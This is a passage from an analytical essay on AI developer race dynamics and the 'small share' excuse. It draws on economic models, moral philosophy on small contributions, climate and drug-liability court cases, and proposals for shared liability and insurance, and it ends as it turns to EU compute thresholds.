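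A fixed hazard seems more realistic for a weapon that any sufficiently capable model could help build, while a proportional hazard seems more realistic for harms that grow with ordinary use.

### More companies, or more compute for each

A developer's share also shrinks when new companies enter. In Gan's model, two racing developers use 11 percent of their compute for research and create a 53 percent risk. Three use 50 percent, and four use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and create an 81 percent risk. Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the developers in these cases, so the rise in risk comes entirely from their behaviour. If each developer's hazard is fixed instead, they may race less hard as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers.

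In Gan's model, every new developer brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead considers more companies dividing the same resources. Each company splits its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. Dividing a fixed pool among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once someone succeeds. The models therefore agree that many small developers are more dangerous than a few large ones, even if their combined compute is the same. The small share that a company might point to is part of the situation that makes every company careless.

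Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which all of them keep racing, even though each expects to be worse off if the goal is reached. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists teach. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This reasoning relies on the claim that others will carry on. In the model, every company is right to believe that claim, and all of them are worse off as a result.

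Their policy conclusions don't always favour taking compute away, because the effect of extra resources on risk reverses at the critical number of companies. More resources for each company always bring the goal closer. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few companies, extra resources can also make development safer, because each company has enough to pursue safety as well as speed. If one company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. That matches the fall from 50 to 35 percent in Gan's baseline, though the rivals in Gan's model would speed up if the prize were small enough.

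### Two companies without a government

Gan's developers choose one research share and keep it, so they can't reward or punish one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time and watch each other. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β as its rival's capability grows, with α larger than β. Safety measures improve at a steady speed *g*, stated as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both companies' profits. If λ is the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, there are three cases:

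- λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β): the companies race, and they can't keep up a joint slowdown.
- λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α: they may both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- λ above (1 − *g*)α: keeping pace can last, but a race in which both always go at full speed can't.

Racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds 1 − *g* to a company's speed. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so a danger below that limit doesn't deter them. A company that slows while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, so it slows willingly only if the danger exceeds that higher limit. Above the higher limit, "the others will carry on" doesn't give the leading company even a selfish reason to race at full speed all the time.

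Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. For each dollar of initial yearly profit, their formulas give two evenly matched companies a value of 40 cents if both keep pace with safety and 34.5 cents if both race. A company slightly ahead gets 34.0 cents if it slows down, finds that its rival never does, and then races again. Trying restraint therefore loses it about half a cent, while mutual restraint would gain it more than five. The parameters are invented, but the example fits the argument for a temporary pause that ends if nobody follows.

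The threat of a renewed race can sustain such restraint if each company soon notices when the other cheats. If models stay hidden until release, a company that cheats can build a lasting lead before the other finds out. Between these two cases, restraint lasts only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to let them confirm when it starts training.

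Whether companies stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an earlier model by the same economists in which stopping is permanent and each company may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. They study a case in which the danger is high enough that each would stop if the other did. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, an endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely.

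Better monitoring doesn't always help in that model. If news of a stop arrives late, each company would rather confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Somewhat faster news reduces the downside of waiting and can make an agreement to stop immediately unworkable, although very fast news makes it workable again. A conditional offer like Anthropic's in June may therefore encourage the waiting it is meant to end.

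### The company that is behind

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows the two companies to have unequal capabilities and describes a different form of restraint for each. If safety isn't too far behind, the leader slows or pauses while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. Then both keep pace with safety. This is the best support in these models for D's demand that others move first.

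This argument assumes that only the most capable model creates danger, so the follower adds none until it catches up. The assumption is reasonable for the first AI able to escape control, but it fails for the biological weapon example, where people go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. The argument also does not excuse D once it has caught up. As in Anthropic's policy, the lead here is in capability, not compute.

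Being behind can also make a company more patient. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies deciding when to release a product that may be unsafe. If arriving first brings a large enough advantage, both may release too early. But if one company's release reveals whether the other's similar product is safe, each may prefer to wait and learn from its rival. D could learn from A's release in this way, and would then give up less than A by being cautious. But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product, which isn't possible with an open-weight model.

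The most dangerous follower may be one that is close behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to use a risky technology. A state far behind gives up on winning and waits. A state that is close behind and would hate to see its rival win cuts corners, because it can't win otherwise. If that close follower catches up, the shared risk falls. A developer a few months behind resembles the close follower more than the distant one, though companies may be less hostile to each other than states are, which would weaken the effect.

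*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives these models some experimental support. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses. The experiment also didn't test whether people endanger others to catch up, because an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk. The results still suggest that a developer with a small share of compute may be under the most pressure to take risks just when its models have become good enough to be dangerous.

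## Thought experiments about small contributions

The economic models explain why D would turn down a delay that would do the four companies together more good than harm, but not whether D would be wrong to do so. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about small contributions to large outcomes, mostly using invented cases in which nobody disputes the facts. These cases bear on two of D's premises: that responsibility follows contribution to the risk, and that the others will carry on regardless of what D does.

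### Why dividing the total goes wrong

Developer D measures its contribution by dividing a total among the parties that produced it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls this the share-of-the-total view and rejects it with a story about a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Three people are on their way, and a rescuer could be the fourth. But a fifth person will take the rescuer's place if necessary, and the rescuer could instead save ten other people elsewhere without help.

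If all five go to the platform, each has a share of 20 lives. That is more than ten, so on the share-of-the-total view the rescuer should join the other four. Ten people would then die needlessly, because those four would have saved the miners anyway.

One could repair the view by subtracting from the rescuer's share the amount by which joining reduces the others' shares. Each person's share is 25 lives with four rescuers and 20 with five, so the fifth rescuer reduces the other four shares by five lives each, or 20 in total. Subtracting that from the rescuer's own 20 leaves a net contribution of zero, which is the right answer.

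But suppose there is no fifth person, and the rescuer could save 50 people elsewhere. The rescuer's share of the miners is only 25, yet if the rescuer leaves to save the 50, all hundred miners will die. To get this case right, one has to add to the rescuer's share the 75 lives that the other three can save only with the rescuer's help. Each of the four then counts as saving all hundred miners, so the total is no longer divided among them. Parfit instead holds that an act harms or benefits people by making them worse or better off than they would have been if the person had acted otherwise.

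D therefore can't infer that it has 5 percent of the responsibility from having 5 percent of the compute, even if it also creates 5 percent of the danger. But the same comparison favours D when another developer really would take its place. The rescuer with a stand-in adds nothing by joining, and if A would release the same model tomorrow with the same risks, D's release adds almost nothing to the danger. Parfit's reasoning supports the replaceability argument in such cases.

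But it also implies that the rescuer should leave. If A is about to supply an identical model, D's version adds almost no benefit for patients or businesses either, and mainly brings D revenue. D's people and chips would do more good on work nobody else is about to do, perhaps safety testing. D can answer that its model would be safer than A's. If so, D isn't fully replaceable, and its case depends on how good its safeguards are.

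### Wrongs that people do together

Parfit's comparison implies that if two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither made him worse off, given what the other did. Parfit rejected the conclusion that neither acted wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong "because it is one of a set of acts that together harm other ...".

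Parfit applied this principle to a case he called the harmless torturers. A thousand torturers once had one victim each. Each torturer turned a switch a thousand times, and although the victim couldn't feel the effect of any single turn, together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. If effects that nobody notices didn't count, all thousand torturers would be innocent, which Parfit considered absurd.

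There are two explanations of why Parfit's Harmless Torturers act wrongly. The first is that each torturer adds a real but unnoticeable amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, which makes a large sum. The second is that each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit believed that unnoticeable pains are possible, but in 1984 he preferred the second explanation because it was less controversial.

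In the biological weapon example, each company counted only the 64 deaths that its own decision added. Under the principle, the four companies together cause all 9,984 expected deaths, and each acts wrongly by taking part.

The principle needs a rule about who belongs to the group. Parfit defines it as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In another of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life in the only way possible, which also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. If X hadn't poisoned the man, Y wouldn't have killed him, so X alone is responsible and Y did the right thing.

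A careful developer in a race might claim to be in Y's position, since a careless rival has already created the danger and the careful company is only reducing the damage. The comparison holds if three things are true:

- the harm would happen anyway;
- the company's own act protects somebody;
- the company would have stopped if its rival had.

If two rivals would each stop when the other did, and each can see what the other is doing, either could end the race by stopping, so neither can excuse itself by saying that the other will carry on regardless. But if four companies are each waiting for the other three, the first to stop changes nothing by itself. This is one reason why offers to stop only if everyone else does are weak.

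By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind about groups. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that he had been mistaken and that moral theory never needs to appeal to what people do together. It is enough to ask what each person had reason to believe. If X and Y didn't know about each other, each had reason to think that his shot would kill. If they had agreed to shoot, each had made the other more likely to shoot. The hard case is a person who is certain, without any agreement, that the other will shoot. Parfit thought that blame in this case might depend on the person's motive.

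Certainty like that is rare, and Parfit had a simpler answer for most other cases. If one person's restraint can't make things worse, and would make them better if enough others joined in, even the slightest chance that they will is a reason to try. When trying alone would make things worse, each person has to predict what the rest will do. Protecting a model from theft seems to be mostly of the first type, apart from its cost. Stopping alone may be of the second type, if Alexander is right that careless companies would take the lead.

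Even a small chance that the other three developers will keep their safeguards can greatly change D's calculation. D counted only 64 deaths because it was sure that all three would drop them. Suppose D instead thinks there is a 90 percent chance that all three will drop them and a 10 percent chance that all three will keep them. Dropping its own safeguard then adds 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 8,000 expected deaths, or about 858.

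Parfit also doubted that it matters where the rest of a harm comes from. If the torture machines are already half on, pressing the button has the same effect on the victims whether other torturers or a bolt of lightning turned them on. This supports measuring a developer's marginal risk, whether the existing danger comes from rivals or from nature. But rivals, unlike lightning, may use the developer's decision as a reason for their own.

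### The chance of making the difference

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan also thinks the effects of single acts are enough. Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing. But if the day's total is a multiple of 25, any one customer could have spared 25 chickens by not buying.

A customer who knows nothing about the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position. The expected harm is

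1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

which is the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more on a factory farm than a customer enjoys eating it, so the customer shouldn't buy one.

Kagan accepts an exception. Suppose a reliable caller tells the customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The butcher will order two crates whether the total is 66 or 67, so the customer's purchase harms no chicken, and Kagan does not object to its direct effects.

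Kagan replies that the case of the harmless torturers, as usually described, is impossible. With none of a thousand switches on, the victim says he feels no pain, and with all of them on, he says he is in agony. Somewhere in between, his answer must change, perhaps only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. At that point, Kagan argues, a single switch has changed how he feels. Each torturer therefore runs some risk of making a difference, just as each customer does.

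Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises two objections to this approach, one of which is that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. The victim's answer must change somewhere, but a single switch may not cause the change, because some other factor might have changed the answer anyway. Defenders of Kagan reply that an earlier switch must then have made the difference, and philosophers still disagree about this.

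Nefsky's other objection, for which she refers to work by the philosopher Mark Budolfson, matters more for companies. The chance that an act makes a difference can be so small that for practical purposes the act makes none. Suppose a customer knows that the butcher's shop nearly always sells between 60 and 70 chickens, so the total will almost never be a multiple of 25. The expected harm from one purchase is then close to zero, although the customers together still cause the butcher to order 50 chickens. Kagan's calculation works only for someone who has no idea how close the total is to a threshold.

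Nefsky's own solution is to deny that an act must make a difference in order to help. She uses Parfit's case of ten thousand thirsty men in a desert and ten thousand people who each have a pint of water. Whatever they pour into a cart is shared among the men, so one pint gives each man only about a drop. Nefsky thinks that adding the pint can still help, much as a voter can reasonably see a vote as progress towards a candidate's victory without thinking the result depends on it. Roughly, an act can help if the good outcome might still not happen because too few people do their part, so another pint doesn't help if the cart is already full.

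The resulting duty is what Kant called imperfect, so people must do their part often enough, but not on every possible occasion. *What is the point of helping?* (Fanciullo, 2020) objects that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in some cases. It adds that if people sometimes have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it can't be the one she identifies.

The idea of helping applies best to D's part in shared work. If the developers are building a common set of safety tests and might end up with too few, D's tests help even if nobody can name a disaster they prevented. An imperfect duty would also let D choose which tests to contribute. Such a duty is a poor fit for the release of dangerous models, because a company that protects nine models out of ten can still cause a catastrophe with the tenth.

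Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also criticises attempts to explain the reason to contribute without appealing to effects. On one such view, the reason to give water is that giving it is a way of taking part in a joint effort. But if the water is useless, it's unclear why giving it counts as taking part, and if showing solidarity is enough, a person could hold up a banner and keep the water. Similarly, an AI company could sign a statement about the dangers of superintelligence and change nothing about its models, so the reasons for precaution have to include the effects of the precautions.

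### Four companies instead of a thousand torturers

Frontier developers mostly don't need a theory of unnoticeable harm, because there are only a few of them and what they do is large and visible. In the invented figures used earlier, D's part of the danger was 500 expected deaths a year, which is too many to call imperceptible.

The puzzle is more serious for a developer's staff, because one engineer among thousands may have little effect on what the company builds. As in the miners' case, a safety researcher whom an equally good colleague would replace can do more good where nobody else is available. A researcher without such a replacement has a reason to stay, as Alexander argues, provided the work makes the company safer.

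Developers do face small probabilities, and Parfit warned against ignoring them when the stakes are high. He imagined nuclear engineers who disregard a one-in-a-million chance that a given component will cause a catastrophe on a given day. If ten reactors each had a thousand such components, they would run that risk a million times in a hundred days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent. Similarly, a very low rate of dangerous answers isn't reassuring by itself when a developer's model answers millions of requests a day.

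Thresholds matter for developers too, but because there are so few developers, each is much more likely than a voter to be decisive. Parfit cites estimates that one vote in a large, closely contested American state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Suppose a pause takes effect if at least three of the four developers join. D's decision determines whether the pause takes effect if exactly two of the others join.

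If A, B and C each have an independent 50 percent chance of joining, the chance that D decides the outcome is 37.5 percent. If each has only a 10 percent chance, it is 2.7 percent. With that 2.7 percent chance, D's decision to join a year's pause that would prevent 10,000 expected deaths would save an average of 270 lives.

D's share of compute doesn't affect that result, because the threshold is a number of companies. It would matter if the threshold were a share of compute. If a pause needed developers with 80 percent of the total, A and B would be enough together, and no pause could happen without both of them, so D's decision could never change the outcome. At 85 percent, D would be decisive whenever A and B joined and C refused. A small share can therefore sometimes excuse D from joining a pause, but only if D knows the threshold.

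### What D must show to rely on replaceability

Philosophers who accept replaceability do so for cases where the facts are very certain. Parfit's rescuer knows that the fifth person will step in, and Kagan's customer knows the day's sales exactly. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (Chappell, 2020) considers people determined to cause a harm and certain to do so whatever one person does. Chappell thinks it would be pointless for that person to hold back, and that the fault lies with the others.

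This clears a lone conscientious company among rivals who are set on doing harm, but not four companies that all follow the same reasoning and together cause the harm. Chappell thinks a moral theory has a problem if people who successfully follow it could together cause such harm. D is also much less certain about what others will do than the people in these examples, because its rivals keep many of their plans secret.

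If D's excuse is that someone else would replace it, D must first say who. Evidence that A would hire D's staff or rent D's chips would support this excuse better than evidence that A is also racing.

The delay before the replacement arrives and the replacement's safeguards also matter. Suppose D's model would cause 500 expected deaths a year for two years, until new defences end the danger, for a total of 1,000. The table shows what D would achieve by not building it.

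| Who would replace D's model | Expected deaths if D holds back | Lives D saves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000 |
| A rival, at once and with equal safeguards | 1,000 | 0 |
| A rival, with 90% probability, six months later and with equal safeguards | 675 | 325 |
| The same, but with a model half as dangerous | 338 | 662 |
| The same, but with a model one and a half times as dangerous | 1,013 | −13 |

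D is fully replaceable only in the second row. If a replacement is very likely but would come six months late, D is still answerable for nearly a third of the deaths. Delays of that length are realistic, given that the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones.

D's restraint does slightly more harm than good in the last row, so D needs evidence that its rival's safeguards are that much worse. A developer can't judge this well, because it can't fully inspect the rival's model and benefits from a low opinion of it. Outside evaluators who had tested both models would be more convincing.

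D must also consider whether releasing its model would speed others up. The evidence on how rivals respond when a company holds back is mixed, and the effect of going ahead is just as uncertain, but it could be large even for a small company. Suppose D's release leads A to bring its next model forward by two months, and A's model causes 5,000 expected deaths a year until the same defences arrive. Those two months add about 833 expected deaths, more than D's own model would cause in a year and a half.

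Even if D could show all of this, that would excuse building the model but not leaving it untested or unprotected.

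## Court rulings on small shares of a large harm

Governments and energy companies sued over climate change have argued, as developer D might, that their share of the harm is too small to matter. Drug makers have raised a related defence about pills that nobody could trace to a manufacturer. Most higher courts that considered these arguments refused to treat a small share as an excuse, but several used the share to set how much the defendant should pay.

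### A country with 0.42 percent of emissions

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued its government for cutting greenhouse gas emissions too slowly. The government had planned to bring emissions in 2020 to 30 percent below their 1990 level, but after 2011 it lowered the target to 20 percent as part of a European plan. The Netherlands produced 0.42 percent of the world's emissions in 2010, according to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*, compared with about 13 percent for the United States and 22 percent for China. The government argued that cutting such a small share would make little difference and that other countries would go on emitting.

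The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected both arguments. It reasoned that countries must not harm one another, and that a country which is partly at fault is partly responsible. If courts accepted these arguments, any country could escape responsibility for its part by pointing to the others or to its own small share. Rejecting them would make every country answer for its part, and all of them would be more likely to contribute.

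The court also relied on the carbon budget, the amount of greenhouse gas that the world can still emit before warming passes a given limit. Every tonne of emissions a country avoids leaves more of the budget, so "no reduction is negligible". This is a good answer if other countries behave as before, but it doesn't address replaceability, because if another country emitted every tonne that the Netherlands saved, the budget would shrink just as fast.

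The judges upheld an order requiring the government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent, the bottom of the 25 to 40 percent range that the UN's climate science panel had given for developed countries. They didn't use the 0.42 percent to calculate the required cut. A small country that makes the same percentage cut as a large one cuts fewer tonnes but makes a similar effort. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the order as implemented.

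The court could name a figure because governments had repeatedly endorsed that range at climate conferences. It said that dividing the burden is normally a political matter and that judges should set a minimum only in clear cases, but that a state must do something. There seems to be no comparable agreement on how much safety work an AI developer owes. A court that followed this reasoning could find that D had to do something, but would struggle to say how much.

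### A company with 0.38 percent

The Dutch ruling rests on a state's duty to protect the lives of its residents, which a company doesn't have in the same form. A German case is closer to D's position. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that melting glaciers have filled. He sued the German energy company RWE, whose power stations had produced about 0.38 percent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions. He asked RWE to pay the same percentage of the cost of protecting his house from a flood, which was roughly €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

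A lower court accepted the small-share defence in 2016. It held that the flood danger would exist without RWE's emissions, and that no single emitter, even a large one, significantly increased it.

The appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), disagreed. On Lliuya's account, the danger would have been smaller without RWE's emissions, and the court considered this enough to make RWE a cause of the danger. It judged whether a contribution was significant by comparing it with the others, so a low percentage wasn't decisive. Each of the world's largest emitters was responsible for less than 3.6 percent of the total. RWE was 23rd on a list of 81, with just over a tenth of the largest emitter's share.

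The court said the test of significance would exclude ordinary people, in reply to RWE's warning that everyone would soon be suing everyone. By the court's figures, RWE emitted about 16 million times as much in a year as the average German. The court also held that Lliuya could sue RWE alone, although many others had contributed, and that the legality of the emissions didn't matter.

D's share would count as significant under this test. D has a tenth of A's compute, which is about the ratio of RWE's emissions to the largest emitter's, and its 5 percent share is larger than that of any emitter on the list.

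D would also find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the danger. The court held that, from the mid-1960s onward, a large energy company could have foreseen the effects of its emissions, because it must keep up with research in its field. A frontier developer that has published a safety framework has itself described the danger.

Lliuya still lost, because court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 percent. His lawyers wanted to multiply this by two to four to allow for further warming, but the court said the chance would still be below 5 percent, which was too low. The low probability protected RWE, although its small share had not. D might also have more success arguing that the probability is low than that its share is small. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of disaster each year adds up to about 26 percent over 30 years,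 but the chance that the disaster harms one particular claimant is much lower. German property law requires a serious threat to the claimant's own property, so a large number of expected deaths elsewhere wouldn't be enough.

The claim failed on the facts, so the court's statements about liability weren't necessary to the result and don't bind other courts, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out. AFP's *German court sets climate precedent but rejects Peruvian farmer's claim* (2025) quotes the court's summary, which said that a polluter who refuses to take preventive measures may have to bear costs "in proportion to their share of the emissions". Lliuya asked only for a proportional share, so the case didn't test whether RWE could owe more. Columbia Law School describes a similar claim in Switzerland, where four residents of an Indonesian island are suing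 the cement company Holcim over a share of 0.42 percent.

### Why a higher German court left the division to lawmakers

A later German judgment is less favourable to such claims. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor* (2026) concerns three leaders of an environmental group who sought to stop a car maker from selling combustion cars after October 2030. The company had 2.88 percent of world car sales, and cars produced 7.42 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, so its share of emissions was about 0.2 percent. The appeal court in Munich had dismissed the claim for several reasons, one of which was that this was an isolated contribution.

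The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, also dismissed the case, but not because the company's share was small. It held that the law gives individual companies no emissions budget, and that only lawmakers can properly divide the burden of reducing emissions. The company had complied with European limits on emissions from new cars, which regulated exactly this danger. Compliance doesn't always prove that a company took enough care, but in this case a judge who demanded more would undermine the lawmakers' decision.

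The claimants feared that continued car sales would lead to drastic climate laws restricting their freedom. Lliuya feared a flood, so this judgment doesn't settle claims like his. But it suggests that the duties a court places on D will depend heavily on whether lawmakers have already set specific rules for the danger.

### An opinion without a defendant

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered the same problem between countries in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion, so there was no defendant pleading a particular share. The court concluded that countries must take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. The care required depends partly on a country's resources, but limited resources don't exempt it altogether.

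A claim isn't ruled out because many countries contributed to the harm, either. The court noted that scientists can determine each country's total contribution to emissions, and that an injured country may hold one country responsible without pursuing all the others. The injured country would still have to show that the other broke an obligation, and that the link between the breach and the damage was sufficiently direct and certain. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and this one contains no formula for dividing compensation.

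The court also said that a country can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. If the same reasoning applied to AI, D's small share wouldn't excuse the government that was supposed to supervise D.

### When nobody knows whose product did it

In the climate cases everyone contributed to the harm. Courts have a different problem when only one company caused an injury and nobody can tell which. For about three decades, American doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of the women's daughters later developed cancer. One of them, Judith Sindell, could not show which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills her mother took.

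In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let a woman sue over harm from pills without identifying their maker, as long as the companies she sued had together supplied a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. The court reasoned that over many such cases each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. This rule, called market-share liability, is the closest thing in law to charging developers by share of compute.

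The more usual rule when several defendants are responsible for the same harm is joint liability. The victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, who must then recover what it can from the others. The same Californian court had applied this rule in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired towards a third man and one of them hit him in the eye. Neither could prove that the other had done it, so both were liable for the full amount. In *Sindell* the court didn't make each company liable for the full amount, because any one of the 200 possible makers was unlikely to have made the pills.

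Suppose A, B, C and D are all legally responsible for a $100 million loss, and that under joint liability they divide it among themselves by share of compute.

| Who can pay | Market-share liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| All four | A $50m, B $30m, C $15m, D $5m | The same in the end, though victims may first collect all $100m from any one |
| All except A | B $30m, C $15m, D $5m; victims lose $50m | B $60m, C $30m, D $10m; victims lose nothing |
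| Only D | D $5m; victims lose $95m | D $100m; victims lose nothing |

The rules differ in who bears the loss when a developer can't pay. Market-share liability leaves it with the victims, as the Californian court confirmed in a later DES case (1988). Under joint liability, victims can recover the full amount from D, which can then claim back everything above its small share from the other developers. If they are bankrupt, D bears the whole loss. Joint liability spares people who had no part in the harm from bearing most of the loss, though it can seem harsh on D.

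### Where AI differs from emissions and pills

A developer's share often won't matter. If records show that D's model broke into a hospital's computers, D owes the full $100 million unless another developer was also at fault.

The origin of an attack could be harder to trace if criminals ran an open-weight model on their own machines and destroyed the evidence. *Sindell* is then a better comparison, but compute would be a poor measure of market share. Manufacturers made DES to a common formula, so a company's share of sales was also a fair estimate of the chance that it had made a given pill. AI models differ much more. In the earlier example, A, B and C block 99 percent of dangerous requests and D blocks 60 percent. Suppose criminals choose a developer in proportion to its compute and try once. For every 100 attempts, these would succeed:

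- A: 50 × 1% = 0.5
- B: 30 × 1% = 0.3
- C: 15 × 1% = 0.15
- D: 5 × 40% = 2

D's model is behind about 68 percent of the successful attempts, so D should pay about $68 million of the $100 million loss, not $5 million. If criminals looked for the weakest safeguards, D's share would be even larger. Similarly, American courts have often refused to apply market-share liability to asbestos because some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others.

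Damage from the race as a whole is more like damage from emissions, because the developers' contributions to the hazard add up, as in Gan's model. A court could then ask, as the Oberlandesgericht Hamm did, whether D's contribution is significant compared with the others'.

Uncertainty about the exact share might not prevent such a claim. Lliuya first put RWE's share at 0.47 percent and later at 0.38 percent, which changed the amount he could claim but not the argument for liability. Similarly, counting OpenAI's share as 28 percent of the five largest developers' compute instead of 11 percent of the world's would greatly change the amount it owed, but would probably have little effect on whether it was liable.

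Causation would be a bigger obstacle. The court in Hamm stressed that carbon dioxide warms the planet by physical laws, with no one else's decision in between. A race works through decisions, as when D releases a model and A chooses to hurry. The Bundesgerichtshof explained in the car case that, under German law, a company that contributes to harm through someone else's decision is usually liable only if it also broke a duty of its own. A claim about the race would therefore be closer to the failed claim against the car maker than to Lliuya's.

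D can't defeat every claim this way. The Bundesgerichtshof also noted that whoever creates a danger must take reasonable precautions, sometimes even against deliberate wrongdoing by a third person. Whatever its share of compute, a developer that omits an obvious safeguard could be at fault when a criminal exploits the omission.

### Charging every nuclear plant for one accident

None of these rules works if the damage is more than the defendants own. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, ten times the combined value of the four companies in the earlier example. A developer that expects to go bankrupt long before paying for all the harm has less reason to prevent it.

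The American nuclear industry has a partial solution to this problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's operator must carry private liability insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess. Each can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5 percent more for claims and legal costs, but pays at most about $25 million per reactor a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the shared charges come to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do.

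If an accident cost $10 billion, the plant's own insurance would pay the first $500 million. The 95 reactors would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million each. An operator with one reactor would owe $100 million and one with 20 would owe $2 billion, though neither had done anything wrong. The charge is the same for every large reactor, regardless of how much power it generates. Operators have never had to pay it, since private insurance covered the claims from the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979.

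Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, has proposed adapting this system to AI. Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent recommends making developers liable for AI catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* develops the insurance side. It favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover the few largest developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk.

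Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout's case for insurance depends on the insurer preventing more harm than this carelessness causes. An insurer can charge risky developers more, inspect their work, refuse to cover them and pay for safety research. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require the insurance.

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes sharing liability in a way closer to the second layer of the nuclear system. If a company couldn't pay for all the damage it caused, the other frontier companies would share the remaining cost. The company at fault would still pay first, but the others would need a rule for dividing the rest.

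That rule affects how much reason a small developer has to be careful. Suppose D alone causes a $100 million loss, its own insurance covers $20 million, and all four developers share the remaining $80 million. If they divide it equally, each pays $20 million, so D and its insurer bear $40 million. If they divide it by compute, A pays $40 million, B $24 million, C $12 million and D $4 million, so D and its insurer bear $24 million.

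Dividing by compute is easier on a company with little money, and it gives A a strong reason to inspect D's safeguards, since A would pay most of the cost of D's mistakes. But it gives D less reason to improve its safeguards. Basing the charge partly on how well each developer protects its models would correct this. In the example, D would then pay more per unit of compute than A.

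## Compute and revenue thresholds in European and American law

The German judges in the car case left lawmakers to decide how much each company must do about a shared danger. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have now decided this for some AI safety duties. They assign the duties by the amount of compute that went into a model and, in the American states, also by the developer's revenue. None of these laws bases duties on a developer's share of the world's or the industry's compute.

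### Europe's line at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company that puts such a model on the European market is its provider. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the provider's basic duties, which are to write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

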